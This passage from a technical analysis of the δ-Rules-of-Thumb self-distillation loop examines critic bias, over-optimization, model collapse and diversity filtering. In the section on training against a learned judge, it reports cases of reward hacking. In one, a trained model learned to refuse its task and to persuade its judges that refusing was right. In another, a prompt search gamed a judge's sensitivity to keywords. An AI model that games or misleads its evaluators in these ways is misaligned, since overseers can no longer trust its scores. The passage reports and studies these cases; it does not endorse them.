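| Final student | 0.86 | 0.71 | 15 | 0.52 |

The critic's acceptance rate starts slightly below the human raters' and ends 15 points above it. The critic accepts at least half of the final student's contexts that people reject. The last column rises steadily, as one would expect if the student's remaining errors were increasingly ones the critic can't detect.

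But the gap hardly grows after the base student. Most of it appears when Flan-T5 replaces GPT-3 as the writer. Even the student trained on contexts the critic hadn't filtered has a gap of 9 points, 12 more than GPT-3. When the students wrote ten contexts per action instead of one, the gap was about 10 points with or without the critic's filtering. Training against the critic therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

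A more likely cause is that the critic learned from GPT-3's mistakes but had to judge those of a much smaller model. The formula's illustrative rates support this. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the critic should pass 54% of GPT-3's contexts, close to the actual 53%. It should pass 52% of the base student's, but it passed 68%. People rated the two models' contexts about equally good, so the critic must have been more lenient with the student's. Perhaps Flan-T5 learned the form of a good context more reliably than the substance, but nobody has compared the two models' errors.

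The raters' standards may also have changed. In the critic's training data, workers accepted about three quarters of GPT-3's contexts, but those who evaluated the finished models accepted only 56%. The evaluation form asked them to distinguish significant from slight effects, which may have made them stricter. A critic trained on the more generous ratings would score any writer's contexts higher than the later raters did. Its average score for GPT-3's contexts was 0.69, 13 points above human validity. This gap narrows slightly over the course of the loop, from 21 points for the base student to 17 for the final one.

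A judge that is equally lenient toward every output does little harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which a judge scores every output too high by the same amount. The judge still ranks the outputs correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring ones can't make quality worse. Errors that favour particular kinds of output do harm, because selection then makes those kinds more common.

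The human scores show that the critic's ranking was useful. People rated the contexts independently of the critic, and their scores rose by 17 points from the base student to the final one. Rao and colleagues don't report how many contexts people rated for each model, so the two-point difference between rounds 1 and 2 may be due to chance, but the overall rise is probably too large to be.

The biggest increase, from 0.62 to 0.71, came after Rao and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.8 to 0.96. This would be surprising if the critic had already removed most of the errors it could detect. More varied training data may explain part of the improvement, but the stricter threshold also seems to have separated good contexts from bad ones more sharply. When the round-2 student wrote ten contexts per action, people judged 63% valid and the critic passed 76%, so valid contexts were at most 2.8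 times as likely to pass as invalid ones. In the published dataset, where every context scored above 0.96, people judged 85.9% of a sample of 1,000 to be valid. To raise the valid share from 63% to 85.9%, valid contexts would have to be about 3.6 times as likely to pass as invalid ones. This estimate is rough because the dataset also contains contexts from earlier rounds.

Even so, a score above 0.96 overstates the chance that a context is valid. If the scores were accurate probabilities, at most 4% of the released contexts would be invalid, but people rejected 14%. At that rate, about 81,000 of the 578,000 contexts don't have the intended effect. *Whether or Where?* (2026) examines this problem in systems that generate several answers and return the one with the highest score. The quality of such a system depends on how often the judge is right about its top-scoring answers. The judge's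 average accuracy is a poor guide to this because it also covers many answers that the system would never choose. The 1,000 human ratings of released contexts are therefore more informative about δ-Rules-of-Thumb than the critic's 86% accuracy on its test data.

### When models train against a learned judge

*Over-optimization* occurs when a model's score from a learned judge keeps rising but its true quality stops improving or falls. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes Gao and colleagues' finding that the gap between score and quality grows predictably the harder a model optimizes. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start as selection becomes stricter. δ-Rules-of-Thumb shows a rise, but two rounds are too few to tell whether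 a fall would follow.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a model with about 120 billion parameters as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, then used those judges to train other models by *reinforcement learning*, which repeatedly makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some judges gave a score directly, as the critic in δ-Rules-of-Thumb does. Most models trained with these judges eventually received the top score of 9 from them, while their scores from the large model fell. A bigger judge delayed this decline but didn't prevent it.

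Agreement with the large model on a fixed test set did not predict how well judges would work in training. After fine-tuning, judges that scored directly agreed with the large model almost as well as judges that first wrote out their reasoning, but only models trained against the reasoning judges received high scores from the large model. When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the highest-scoring model had learned to refuse the task and persuade the judges that refusing was right. It also fooled a different judge on a public benchmark, where its creative writing scored higher than that of several much stronger models.

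The student in δ-Rules-of-Thumb is unlikely to produce elaborate tricks that fool the critic. Two rounds of filtering give it far less opportunity to exploit a judge's errors than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning would. It also learns only from contexts that pass, with no extra reward for a score of 0.99 over one of 0.81. But a classifier can still fail in simpler ways. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated search for better prompts, guided by a judge that was sensitive to keywords. Although nobody had directed it to exploit this weakness, the search raised scores by imitating the expected wording, which was easier than improving the answers. The student could similarly add morally loaded words such as "vulnerable" or "abusive" whether or not they fit the action. Comparing the critic's scores for contexts with and without such words would show whether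 it rewards them.

A milder form of training also produced a decline. In *Learning from Self-Generated Responses* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a model with 4 billion parameters learned from its own solutions to reasoning problems. A frozen copy of the original model rated each solution from 1 to 5, and solutions with confident high ratings counted for more in training. Average accuracy on eleven benchmarks rose from 61.6% to 70.5% after 150 steps, then fell to 68.0% by step 300. During that fall, the share of confident top ratings among the well-rated solutions rose from about 35% to 43%, so someone relying only on the judge's ratings would have continued training past the best point. Pan and colleagues don't establish that the judge caused the fall, and the model's accuracy still ended well above where it started.

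### Did the student beat GPT-4?

Rao and colleagues also compared their final student with larger models on 1,000 of the test actions. The critic was the only judge.

| Model | Critic validity | Average critic score |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Final student | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The paper concludes that its student outperforms all the other models. Human ratings support this for GPT-3, which scored 0.56 to the student's 0.71. There are no human ratings for GPT-4, and the critic isn't a neutral judge, because every context the final student trained on had scored above 0.96 with it.

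The final student's human score is 0.71, six points below the critic's score for GPT-4. People would therefore rate the student higher than GPT-4 only if the critic overrates GPT-4 by more than six points. Either result is possible, since the critic underrated GPT-3 by three points and overrated the unfiltered student by nine. If it underrates GPT-4 by three points too, people would judge about 80% of GPT-4's contexts valid, and GPT-4 would be clearly better than the student.

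Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured a related bias in *Preference Leakage*. They trained small models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models compare the students' answers in pairs. In most pairings, judges favoured the student trained on their own answers, and the smallest students benefited most. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no such bias when paired with each other. In δ-Rules-of-Thumb, the critic selected the training data instead of writing it, so the size of the bias may differ, but the student could still pick up whatever features the judge prefers.

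The conditions also favoured the student, which had trained specifically for this task, while GPT-4 received the same prompt as GPT-3, without any examples. A few examples might have raised GPT-4's score. The comparison therefore supports only the claim that a small specialised model can satisfy this critic more often than GPT-4 did without examples.

Having people rate a few hundred contexts from GPT-4 and the student, mixed together and unlabelled, could have settled the matter for δ-Rules-of-Thumb. *ActReview* (2026) reports a similar check on a model that writes peer reviews. GPT-5.4 helped train the model and also judged its reviews. Claude, which had no part in the training, and human annotators then judged the same 200 pairs of reviews without knowing which model wrote which. All three preferred the new model to each of its competitors, and the two AI judges were about equally close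 to the human verdicts. A judge that helped train a model can therefore still give a correct result.

GPT-4 is also an old model to compare against. No one seems to have published a test of how well models from 2025 or 2026 write contexts for the actions in δ-Rules-of-Thumb. The closest recent studies give models finished dilemmas. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, asked four models to list everyone affected and state what they didn't know before choosing an action. On 100 everyday dilemmas, this reduced the share of answers that considered at most one affected party from as much as 31% to under 1%. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that 13 models gave much the same kinds of moral reasons for six very different dilemmas. This could make them worse at writing contexts, which have to fit the particular action. But current models are far more capable than GPT-4 was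 in 2023, and the student's uncertain lead over GPT-4 is no reason to expect it to beat them.

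## What repeated rounds of retraining add

Rao and colleagues used the same critic and threshold to filter GPT-3's first batch and both rounds of the student's own contexts. In theory, a student that had learned perfectly from the filtered first batch would have gained no validity from either round.

### Why the same filter works only once

Let p₀(y) be the probability that a student writes the context y for a given action, and let A(y) again be 1 if the critic accepts y and 0 if it doesn't. A student that learns perfectly from the survivors writes y with probability

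p₁(y) = p₀(y) · A(y) / Z,

where Z is the share of the earlier contexts that passed. If 64% passed, every accepted context becomes 1/0.64, or about 1.6, times as likely.

In the next round, every context the student writes passes, so Z is 1 and

p₂(y) = p₁(y) · A(y) / 1 = p₁(y).

The critic has nothing left to remove, so any later gain in validity must come from imperfect learning, new actions or a stricter threshold. In the earlier example with obvious and hidden errors, validity rose in later rounds because the student copied only the proportions of each kind of context, and a new context of a given kind was as likely to fail as before.

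The real students were far from perfect. Rao and colleagues had each of them write ten contexts per direction for the test actions. On average, this many of the ten failed:

| Judge | Base student | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 3.60 | 2.92 | 2.40 |
| Human raters | 4.64 | 3.96 | 3.74 |

The base student had trained only on contexts that the critic accepted, yet the critic rejected more than a third of the contexts the student wrote. Each round of retraining then removed a little under a fifth of the remaining failures, as judged by the critic. By human evaluation, the first round removed 15% and the second only 6%.

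Some of these failures probably happened because the test actions were new. A student may have learned that illness excuses cancelling a party without having learned what excuses missing a funeral.

Unlimited data and a perfect checker would not always make the student perfect in one round either. In the linear regression that Yi and colleagues analyse, filtering moves the fitted line towards the checker's estimate, but the retrained model scatters its new points around that line as widely as before. The next round removes the points that fall outside the range the checker accepts, which moves the line closer again. Apart from sampling noise, each round multiplies the distance to the checker's estimate by a factor ρ below 1, so k rounds multiply it by ρᵏ.

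Yi and colleagues also retrained a 135-million-parameter language model that summarises news articles for 15 rounds. In each round, it trained on the 12.5% of its summaries that best matched the wording of human-written ones. Its scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while the scores of a model trained without filtering stayed near their starting value. The filter kept a fixed share of the summaries, so the score needed to pass could rise as the model improved. δ-Rules-of-Thumb kept the required score fixed during its two rounds.

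### Picking the best of several

A filter that prefers better candidates, instead of accepting all that are good enough, keeps changing the model in every round. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse the case in which a user picks one of K candidates and the model trains on the picks. Each candidate y has a reward r(y), a number for how much the user likes it, and the user picks it with a probability proportional to e^r(y). When K is very large, one round of perfect training gives

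p_{t+1}(y) ∝ p_t(y) · e^r(y),

and t rounds multiply the original probability by e^(t·r(y)) before rescaling. Suppose a student is equally likely to justify an action by an emergency or by permission, and the emergency has a reward one point higher. After one round, the student is 2.7 times as likely to write about the emergency. After five rounds, it is 148 times as likely.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least

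((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^r) / e^(r*),

where Var is the variance across the model's outputs and r* is the highest reward the model can reach. The rise stops only when everything the model writes has the same reward. A yes/no filter reaches that point after a single round, because all survivors count equally.

They also tested the idea on a model that generates small photographs in ten classes. In each round it produced 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 of them. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an aeroplane, the model came to produce almost only aeroplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in whatever class it recognised, the ten classes still became more and more unequal. This was unintended, and happened because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

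The critic in δ-Rules-of-Thumb may also give more confident scores on some themes, such as drunk driving or abuse. If Rao and colleagues had favoured the highest scores in every round, those themes could have crowded out subtler ones. They moved towards favouring high scores when they raised the threshold to 0.96.

Users' preferences may also change during retraining. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that preferences shift towards what the model already produces. An output with a large enough initial advantage then dominates permanently, so the result depends on the starting conditions. The critic in δ-Rules-of-Thumb is frozen, so its preferences can't shift. But people who rate thousands of machine-written contexts might come to prefer what the model writes, and retraining a critic on their ratings could then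 reinforce what the model already does.

Both groups found that reference data, such as real photographs, counteract this narrowing. When Ferbach and colleagues trained on a mixture of two thirds real photographs, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose. Wei and colleagues prove that the loop ends in the same state wherever it starts if the share of reference data is large enough.

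### Model collapse and the value of older data

*Model collapse* is the decline of a model trained repeatedly on its own output. It can happen even when the output is not filtered. Suppose one in n of a model's contexts concerns a religious duty, and the model writes n contexts for its next training set. The probability that none of them concerns a religious duty is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37% when n is large. A model trained only on such a set has no examples from which to learn to write contexts about religious duties.

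*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error that can accumulate from one generation to the next: too small a sample, a model that can't represent the true distribution, and training that doesn't find the best fit.

How fast they accumulate depends on what happens to the older data. Consider a model that estimates an average from n measurements with variance σ², generates n new measurements around its estimate, and estimates again. If it discards the old data, each round adds a fresh error with variance σ²/n. After t rounds, the total is

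t · σ²/n,

which grows without limit. If the model keeps all its data, the batch in round s makes up only 1/s of the pool, and its error counts for correspondingly less. The total is then

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) · σ²/n,

which never exceeds about 1.64 · σ²/n. (This treats the spread of the generated data as constant.)

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that accumulating generated data alongside the real data prevents collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives a stronger result for linear regression. With probability one, the error grows without limit if each batch replaces the last, but not if the model keeps all the data.

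The most recent result concerns data from the web, where nobody can reliably tell real from generated text. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study a model that estimates the mean and spread of a normal distribution from everything collected so far. Each new batch mixes real and generated data without labels. Any fixed share of real data, however small, eventually leads the model to the right answer. With equal batches, the share may even shrink towards zero, as long as the sum over all rounds of

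(real share in round t) / t

grows without limit. A share that falls like 1/log t is enough, but one that falls like 1/√t isn't. "Eventually" can take very long, however. Once more than half of each batch is generated, the estimate of the mean improves more slowly, and the slowdown has no limit as the generated share approaches 100%.

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on an accumulated mixture of real and generated data can avoid collapse and still end up worse than one trained on the real data alone. Some of the disagreement in this literature is about what "collapse" means. Some researchers use the word only when errors grow without limit, while others use it whenever generated data make a model worse than its predecessor.

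Rao and colleagues replaced the data in each round, which is the riskier choice in these analyses. But they trained students for only two rounds, started each student from the previous one's parameters, and supplied new human-written actions every time. The critic also added information from human ratings. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) shows how much such a check can matter. A model trained on 10 million unchecked solutions to arithmetic problems did worse than the model that wrote them. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled.

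In δ-Rules-of-Thumb, the critic's count of distinct valid contexts rose from 5.63 out of ten for the base student to 6.15 after round 2, whereas a collapse should have lowered it. The final student also trained on accumulated data, but people had written none of the contexts. The theorems about real data therefore don't apply directly, and they don't guarantee that a much longer loop of this kind would avoid collapse.

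### Two rounds against one

To test whether the second round helped, Rao and colleagues trained a comparison student in a single round. The base student wrote contexts for the actions of both rounds, and the comparison student trained on all 869,000 surviving contexts at once. The two-round student trained on the same actions for the same total number of steps, but a better student had written the second half of its contexts.

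The table includes the *defeasibility score*. Each context gets 1 if people say it shifts the judgment significantly, 0.5 if slightly and 0 if not at all, and the score is the average of these values.

| Measure | Round 1 only | One round, all actions | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 434,000 | 869,000 | 434,000, then 466,000 |
| Critic validity | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Human validity | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
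| Defeasibility score | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Valid out of ten (critic) | 7.08 | 7.19 | 7.60 |
| Valid out of ten (human) | 6.04 | 6.01 | 6.26 |
| Valid and distinct out of ten (human) | 5.05 | 5.08 | 5.21 |

Doubling the number of actions without a second round changed very little, as the first two columns show. The second round raised critic validity by four points, which is too large a difference to be chance with 6,000 test actions. However, people gave the most likely contexts from the one-round and two-round students the same ratings for validity and size of the shift. When each student wrote ten contexts, people accepted an average of 0.25 more from the two-round student.

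The two-round student wins on almost all measures, and Rao and colleagues conclude from this that successive rounds are effective. But its clearest wins are on the critic's measures, and the critic also chose the training data. The human results are compatible with a small gain or none. Even if people had rated 1,000 contexts per student, the study could easily have missed a true difference of three or four points.

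A second round still takes little extra work, since both students required about the same amount of writing and training. Even a gain of two points would justify splitting the work in half. But the comparison gives no reason to expect much from a third or fourth round.

### The larger jump after the second round

Human validity rose from 0.62 after round 2 to 0.71 for the final student, and the defeasibility score rose from 0.50 to 0.56. Besides the stricter threshold, the number of actions also changed, growing from roughly 40,000 per round to 115,000, with about five contexts each instead of about twelve. The training set also combined contexts from GPT-3 and three successive students, and the final student may have started from different parameters.

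The stricter threshold is the most likely cause, because it is the only one of these changes that would raise the critic's scores even for a perfectly trained student. Strict filtering also produced a gain of similar size for West and colleagues, whose student improved by nine points in a single pass, but they compared it with no filtering, while Rao and colleagues raised an existing threshold.

Rao and colleagues could have run a better test with the data they already had. They could have removed every context that scored 0.96 or less from the comparison student's 869,000 training contexts and trained a new student on the rest. If people had judged about 71% of the new student's contexts valid, the second round would have been unnecessary. A result near 62% would have suggested that the improvement came from the additional actions or the better writers.

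### An earlier loop with the same pattern

*I2D2* (Bhagavatula, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) retrained a model on its own output before Rao and colleagues did. The model, GPT-2 XL, wrote generics, which are general statements that allow exceptions, such as "birds can fly". It was poor at this and tended to ramble, so *I2D2* restricted its word choice, for example by allowing at most one function word such as "in" or "of" and no connectives such as "although". The model generated ten statements for each of 1.6 million prompts. A critic then selected the ones that looked true, and GPT-2 XL trained on those.

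Human raters accepted 45% of the original model's statements, 58% after one round of retraining and 62% after two. They rated the statements before the critic removed any, so these figures measure what the model itself had learned. The first round eliminated 24% of the errors, and the second eliminated 10% of the rest. In δ-Rules-of-Thumb, the corresponding reductions in human ratings of error were 15% and 6%, so in both projects the second reduction was less than half the first. Bhagavatula and colleagues stopped after two rounds for lack of resources and expected later gains to shrink further.

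The agreement between the two loops is more interesting because they differ. I2D2 reused the same prompts in every round, so new training prompts can't explain its gains. Its pseudocode also retrains the critic on newly labelled statements each round, which should help the critic catch the latest errors. But the main text describes only one set of about 12,000 labelled statements, so the critic may have changed less than the pseudocode suggests. Bhagavatula and colleagues didn't train a one-round model for comparison.

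Even after retraining, GPT-2 XL wrote acceptable statements less often than GPT-3, which did so 82% of the time. I2D2 overtook GPT-3 only after the critic filtered its output, when people accepted over 90% of the remaining statements. That is good enough for a dataset, but the unfiltered figure is the relevant one for using the retrained model without a critic.

### Self-distillation in 2026

Later work has applied self-distillation to moral decisions, where the filter can be simpler. *MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) asks a model whether an action is acceptable to a particular character. In one example, a fire chief in Oregon took home wood from trees that his firefighters had cut down, and the model must judge whether punishing him is acceptable to a character who values ethical conduct in public service but also forgives honest mistakes. The correct answer is "ambiguous", because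 the character's values conflict in this case.

MET is a prompting method in which the model first picks relevant considerations from a list of 37, such as rights, harms and benefits, or responsibility, and then reasons about them in the user's language. In the fire chief's case, the model picked ten considerations, mentioned two and answered "yes".

MET-D adds a single round of self-distillation. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, writes 500 dilemmas and 2,500 characters in each of six languages, with the characters' values chosen so that the correct answer is known. The smaller model then reasons about each case, and Lee and colleagues keep the reasoning only if it reaches the correct answer. They balance the remaining examples so that "yes", "no" and "ambiguous" are equally common, then train the smaller model on them.

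Scores are F1 averaged over the possible answers. On the paper's own six-language test, prompting alone did not change Qwen3-4B's score of 58.8, while training raised it to 62.8. Two other models gained 3.3 and 3.8 points. The trained Qwen3-4B still scored 61.4 when it answered without any list of considerations, so most of the improvement came from training. But on a separate English test, one of the three models fell from 40.0 to 35.0 because it now gave clear-cut answers too often.

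MET-D doesn't need a learned critic because the correct answers are known. But with only three possible answers, a model can often reach the right one through bad reasoning. In a check of 20 English examples, the share of selected considerations that the model used rose from 52% to 61%, but Lee and colleagues also found cases where it mentioned more of them without weighing them against each other. A similar filter for δ-Rules-of-Thumb would require knowing in advance which contexts are valid, and free-form contexts have no answer key. The balancing step would be easier to reuse. Limiting the number of contexts per action would stop actions with many contexts that pass the filter from dominating the training set.

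Other methods keep all of a model's answers and give some more weight than others. Pan and colleagues compute the weight of a solution as

w = ½ · (rating × judge's confidence) + ½ · (student's uncertainty),

with each quantity scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A solution with a poor rating can therefore still count if the student was unsure while writing it. This is less reckless than it sounds, because the student doesn't simply copy the solution. A second copy of the model reads the question and the finished solution, with a warning that the solution may be misleading, and predicts each next word. The student learns to match those predictions without seeing the finished solution in advance.

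Pan and colleagues found that the judge's confidence was informative when they compared its ratings of 200 solutions with those of GPT-5.6. The rating alone explained 21% of the variation in GPT-5.6's scores, and rating and confidence together explained 59%. The critic in δ-Rules-of-Thumb also produces a graded score, but the loop discards most of that information when it converts the score into a yes or no. Using the score as a weight would keep the information but also bring back the sharpening that Ferbach and colleagues describe.

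Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, train a model without a judge. They show one copy of the model an expert's answer to the question, called a demonstration, and train another copy to match the first copy's predictions without seeing the demonstration. On a task that required choosing the right software tool, the model succeeded 42% of the time on its own and 100% of the time with the demonstration. The demonstration solves the same request, so the perfect score is unsurprising, but the model's reasoning was also sound in all 50 cases they read.

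This method has an implicit reward. If d is the demonstration, an answer y receives

r(y) = log p(y | d) − log p(y),

so the model favours answers that the demonstration makes more likely. Multiplying p(y) by e^r(y) gives exactly p(y | d), the predictions of the copy that has seen the demonstration. The formula has the same form as the one for picking the best of many candidates, but the reward comes from an example instead of a user's choice.

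A model that writes moral contexts could use the human-written ones in δ-NLI as demonstrations, once someone had reversed the labels for condemned actions. These would guide the model on every word instead of giving it one verdict per context. Nobody appears to have tried this, and a demonstration could lead the model to imitate one person's excuse for an action when many others are possible.

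## Keeping the generated contexts different from one another

The critic could pass ten rewordings of the same good excuse, so Rao and colleagues added a second filter to remove repeats. It compares only contexts generated for the same action and the same direction.

### How the entailment filter works

One context *entails* another if the truth of the first implies the truth of the second. For example, "a fire at a barbecue with friends" entails "a fire at a barbecue", but not the other way round. RoBERTa-Large, a language model trained on labelled pairs of sentences, estimates the probability P(a, b) that context a entails context b. The filter treats a and b as duplicates only if each entails the other, meaning that P(a, b) and P(b, a) are both at least 0.5.

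The filter goes through the contexts in order. It accepts the context cᵢ if at least one of three things holds for every earlier context cⱼ:

the filter rejected cⱼ, or P(cᵢ, cⱼ) < 0.5, or P(cⱼ, cᵢ) < 0.5.

The following contexts for making "setting a fire" more acceptable are invented, and so are the probabilities.

| Order | Context | Comparison with the contexts kept so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
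| 1 | at a barbecue | nothing to compare | kept |
| 2 | at a barbecue with friends | entails the first (0.97), but the first doesn't entail it (0.12) | kept |
| 3 | during a cookout | entails the first (0.91), and the first entails it (0.86) | removed |
| 4 | to keep warm while camping | no entailment either way | kept |

The filter removes paraphrases but keeps elaborations. It removes the cookout because it means the same as the barbecue. It keeps "at a barbecue with friends", although the friends hardly matter to how the fire is judged, and it would also keep "at a barbecue with friends on a Sunday". In each case the more detailed context entails the less detailed one, but not the reverse.

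A stricter rule could remove any context that entails an earlier one, but it would also remove useful contexts. "In a forest during a drought" entails "in a forest", yet the drought adds a serious new reason against setting a fire. Comparing the rationales might work better, because entailment between contexts doesn't show whether an added detail matters morally. The barbecue and the campfire probably share the rationale that someone is controlling the fire, whereas the drought would need a different one.

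### Which duplicate survives

The entailment filter keeps the earlier of two duplicates, even if the critic would give the later one a higher score. If the filter runs before the critic, as in the pseudocode, the critic can then reject the version that was kept, and the training set loses both versions of the idea, as in the earlier example of the missing sister.

Running the entailment filter before the critic can lose more ideas when there are more paraphrases. If an idea appears in m versions and each has an independent chance q of passing the critic, the idea survives with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ when the critic runs first, but only q when the entailment filter runs first. For three versions with a 70% chance each, the idea survives 97% of the time with the critic first and 70% with the filter first. The real difference is probably smaller, because the critic is likely to give paraphrases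 similar scores.

The published dataset can lose valid contexts even when the critic runs first, as in the main text. Suppose the barbecue scores 0.85 and the cookout 0.97. Both pass the threshold of 0.8 during a round, and the entailment filter keeps the barbecue because it came first. The barbecue would then have failed the threshold of 0.96 that Rao and colleagues used for the release, leaving neither context in the dataset. Sorting the contexts by critic score before removing duplicates would have prevented both kinds of loss.

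The filter removed 12% of the valid contexts in round 1 and 18% in round 2. This reduced the round 1 training set from 492,000 contexts to 434,000, and the round 2 set from 567,000 to 466,000.

### Training with less variety

Rao and colleagues tested the effect of variety by *ablation*, leaving out one part of a method and measuring what changes. They trained one set of students without the entailment filter and another on only the most likely context for each action and direction. Each student then generated ten contexts per direction for the test actions, and people judged which were valid. The distinct count is the number of valid contexts left after removing duplicates, apparently with the same entailment model that filtered the training data.

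| Training data | Round 1: valid | Round 1: valid and distinct | Round 2: valid | Round 2: valid and distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 6.04 | 5.05 | 6.26 | 5.21 |
| No entailment filter | 5.93 | 4.97 | 5.93 | 4.73 |
| Most likely context only | 5.74 | 2.54 | 6.13 | 2.16 |

Training on only the most likely context halved the number of distinct contexts in round 1 and more than halved it in round 2, while the number of valid contexts hardly changed. A student model trained on one context per action learns to repeat that context, and a second round of the same training makes this worse.

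These students also had only about an eighth as much training data, but a small training set doesn't by itself make a student repetitive. The base student was trained on 85,000 of GPT-3's contexts and still wrote 4.78 distinct valid contexts out of ten.

Leaving out the entailment filter made much less difference. In round 1, the number of distinct contexts fell by 0.08, though by the critic's count it rose from 5.83 to 5.89. In round 2, it fell by 0.48 in the human evaluation, but more than half of that drop came from having fewer valid contexts. The share of valid contexts that were distinct fell from 83% to 80%. Most of the variety in δ-Rules-of-Thumb therefore comes from training on many sampled contexts per action, and the entailment filter adds a little.

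The true benefit may be even smaller. If the same entailment model filters the training data and counts the distinct contexts, a student model can raise its count by adding details that break entailment in one direction, such as the friends at the barbecue.

### More distinct contexts, but a smaller share

Over the whole loop, the number of distinct valid contexts rose from 4.78 to 5.69 out of ten. Rao and colleagues report this as an improvement in diversity. However, the share of valid contexts that were distinct fell, a figure they don't report. The last column gives the same share when the critic judges validity instead of people.

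| Student | Valid | Valid and distinct | Share distinct | Share distinct (critic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base student | 5.36 | 4.78 | 89% | 88% |
| After round 1 | 6.04 | 5.05 | 84% | 82% |
| After round 2 | 6.26 | 5.21 | 83% | 81% |
| Final student | 7.26 | 5.69 | 78% | 77% |

The final student wrote 1.90 more valid contexts than the base student, but only 0.91 more distinct ones, so more than half of the additional valid contexts were repeats.

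Part of the falling share is arithmetic. Among n valid contexts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair is a chance for a repeat. The base student's 5.36 valid contexts form about 11.7 pairs and contain 0.58 repeats, or 5 per 100 pairs. The final student's 7.26 form about 22.7 pairs and contain 1.57 repeats, or 7 per 100. At the base student's rate, the final student would have written 1.13 repeats, and 84% of its valid contexts would have been distinct. So a little under half of the fall comes from having more valid contexts to compare, and the rest from a student that repeats itself more. (This treats every action as average, so it is only approximate.)

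Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, found the same pattern in models that wrote 32 computer programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors on a set of test inputs, and two programs as the same if they produced the same outputs. Their main measure, *effective semantic diversity*, is the number of distinct valid programs divided by the total number written. The corresponding calculation for δ-Rules-of-Thumb gives 0.48 for the base student and 0.57 for the final student.

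Shypula and colleagues found that training on human preferences raised this measure. The trained models' valid programs were more repetitive, but there were so many more of them that the number of distinct ones still grew. The final student is better for someone who wants ten usable contexts for an action, but someone who wants to know how many different things could matter to the action gains less than the validity figures suggest.

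### Repetition across actions

The entailment filter can't detect a context that is repeated across thousands of actions. If the student writes "the person is vulnerable" once for each of 40,000 actions, every copy passes.

The published statistics allow a rough estimate of this kind of repetition. Rao and colleagues count 182,000 unique three-word sequences in 578,000 contexts. A context of 11.7 words, the average length, contains 9.7 such sequences, so the whole dataset contains

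578,000 × 9.7 ≈ 5.6 million.

Each unique sequence would therefore occur about 31 times on average. The dataset has about one unique sequence for every three contexts, whereas the 115,000 human-written actions contain 110,000, almost one per action.

Rao and colleagues don't explain how they counted the sequences. If they used a sample or left out rare sequences, the true repetition is lower. Any large body of English also repeats phrases such as "someone who is". Because each added text contributes fewer new sequences as a collection grows, the comparison with the actions makes the contexts look too repetitive. A fairer comparison would use an equal number of contexts written by people, such as those in δ-NLI.

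The strengthening and weakening contexts also share many sequences. Strengthening contexts contain 108,000 unique sequences and weakening contexts 130,000, but together they contain only 182,000, so about 56,000 must occur in both. That is roughly half of the sequences in the strengthening contexts. Some of the shared sequences are probably ordinary phrases, and others may describe situations that make one action excusable and another wrong.

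The topics are more varied than the phrases. Rao and colleagues ran BERTopic, a program that groups texts by content, on 10,000 of the contexts. The largest topic was pets, with 191 contexts, followed by projects and vulnerable people with 162 each. The public, supervisors, safety, gifts and elderly people came next. Each topic covered less than 2% of the sample, and the 41 topics in the published list together covered 38%.

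But ten of these topics share a moral idea and together make up about a tenth of the sample: vulnerable people, elderly people, minors, children, mental health, abuse, neglect, harm, protection and safety. A context about an elderly neighbour and one about a frightened child differ in topic but may appeal to the same duty to protect someone weaker. The rationales are somewhat more concentrated. Their largest topic, friends, has 328 of the 10,000 entries, and "taking advantage" has 199.

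Rao and colleagues also sorted 200 contexts by hand according to the kind of information each adds. Frequent kinds were the role of the person acting, the role of someone else involved, and the object, time or place. Other contexts described how the people involved relate to each other. So the contexts don't all follow one template. The sorting doesn't measure how often the same role or place recurs, and 200 contexts, about one in 2,900, are too few to find out.

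Running the entailment filter on the whole dataset would be impractical because it would have to compare about 167 billion pairs of contexts, each in both orders. It would also remove too much, because a context can be informative for more than one action. An emergency may excuse both speeding and missing a meeting, and a model should learn both. A gentler option would be to count how often each idea occurs and give common ones less weight in training. Stock contexts that would fit almost any action are harder to handle, because they add little about the action itself.

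### Other ways to measure variety

Bhagavatula and colleagues faced a similar problem with the general statements that I2D2 wrote, and borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. In *mark and recapture*, researchers catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. The more marked animals they find in the second group, the smaller the population must be. If the first group has M members, the second has C, and R of those are recaptures, the Chapman estimate of the population is

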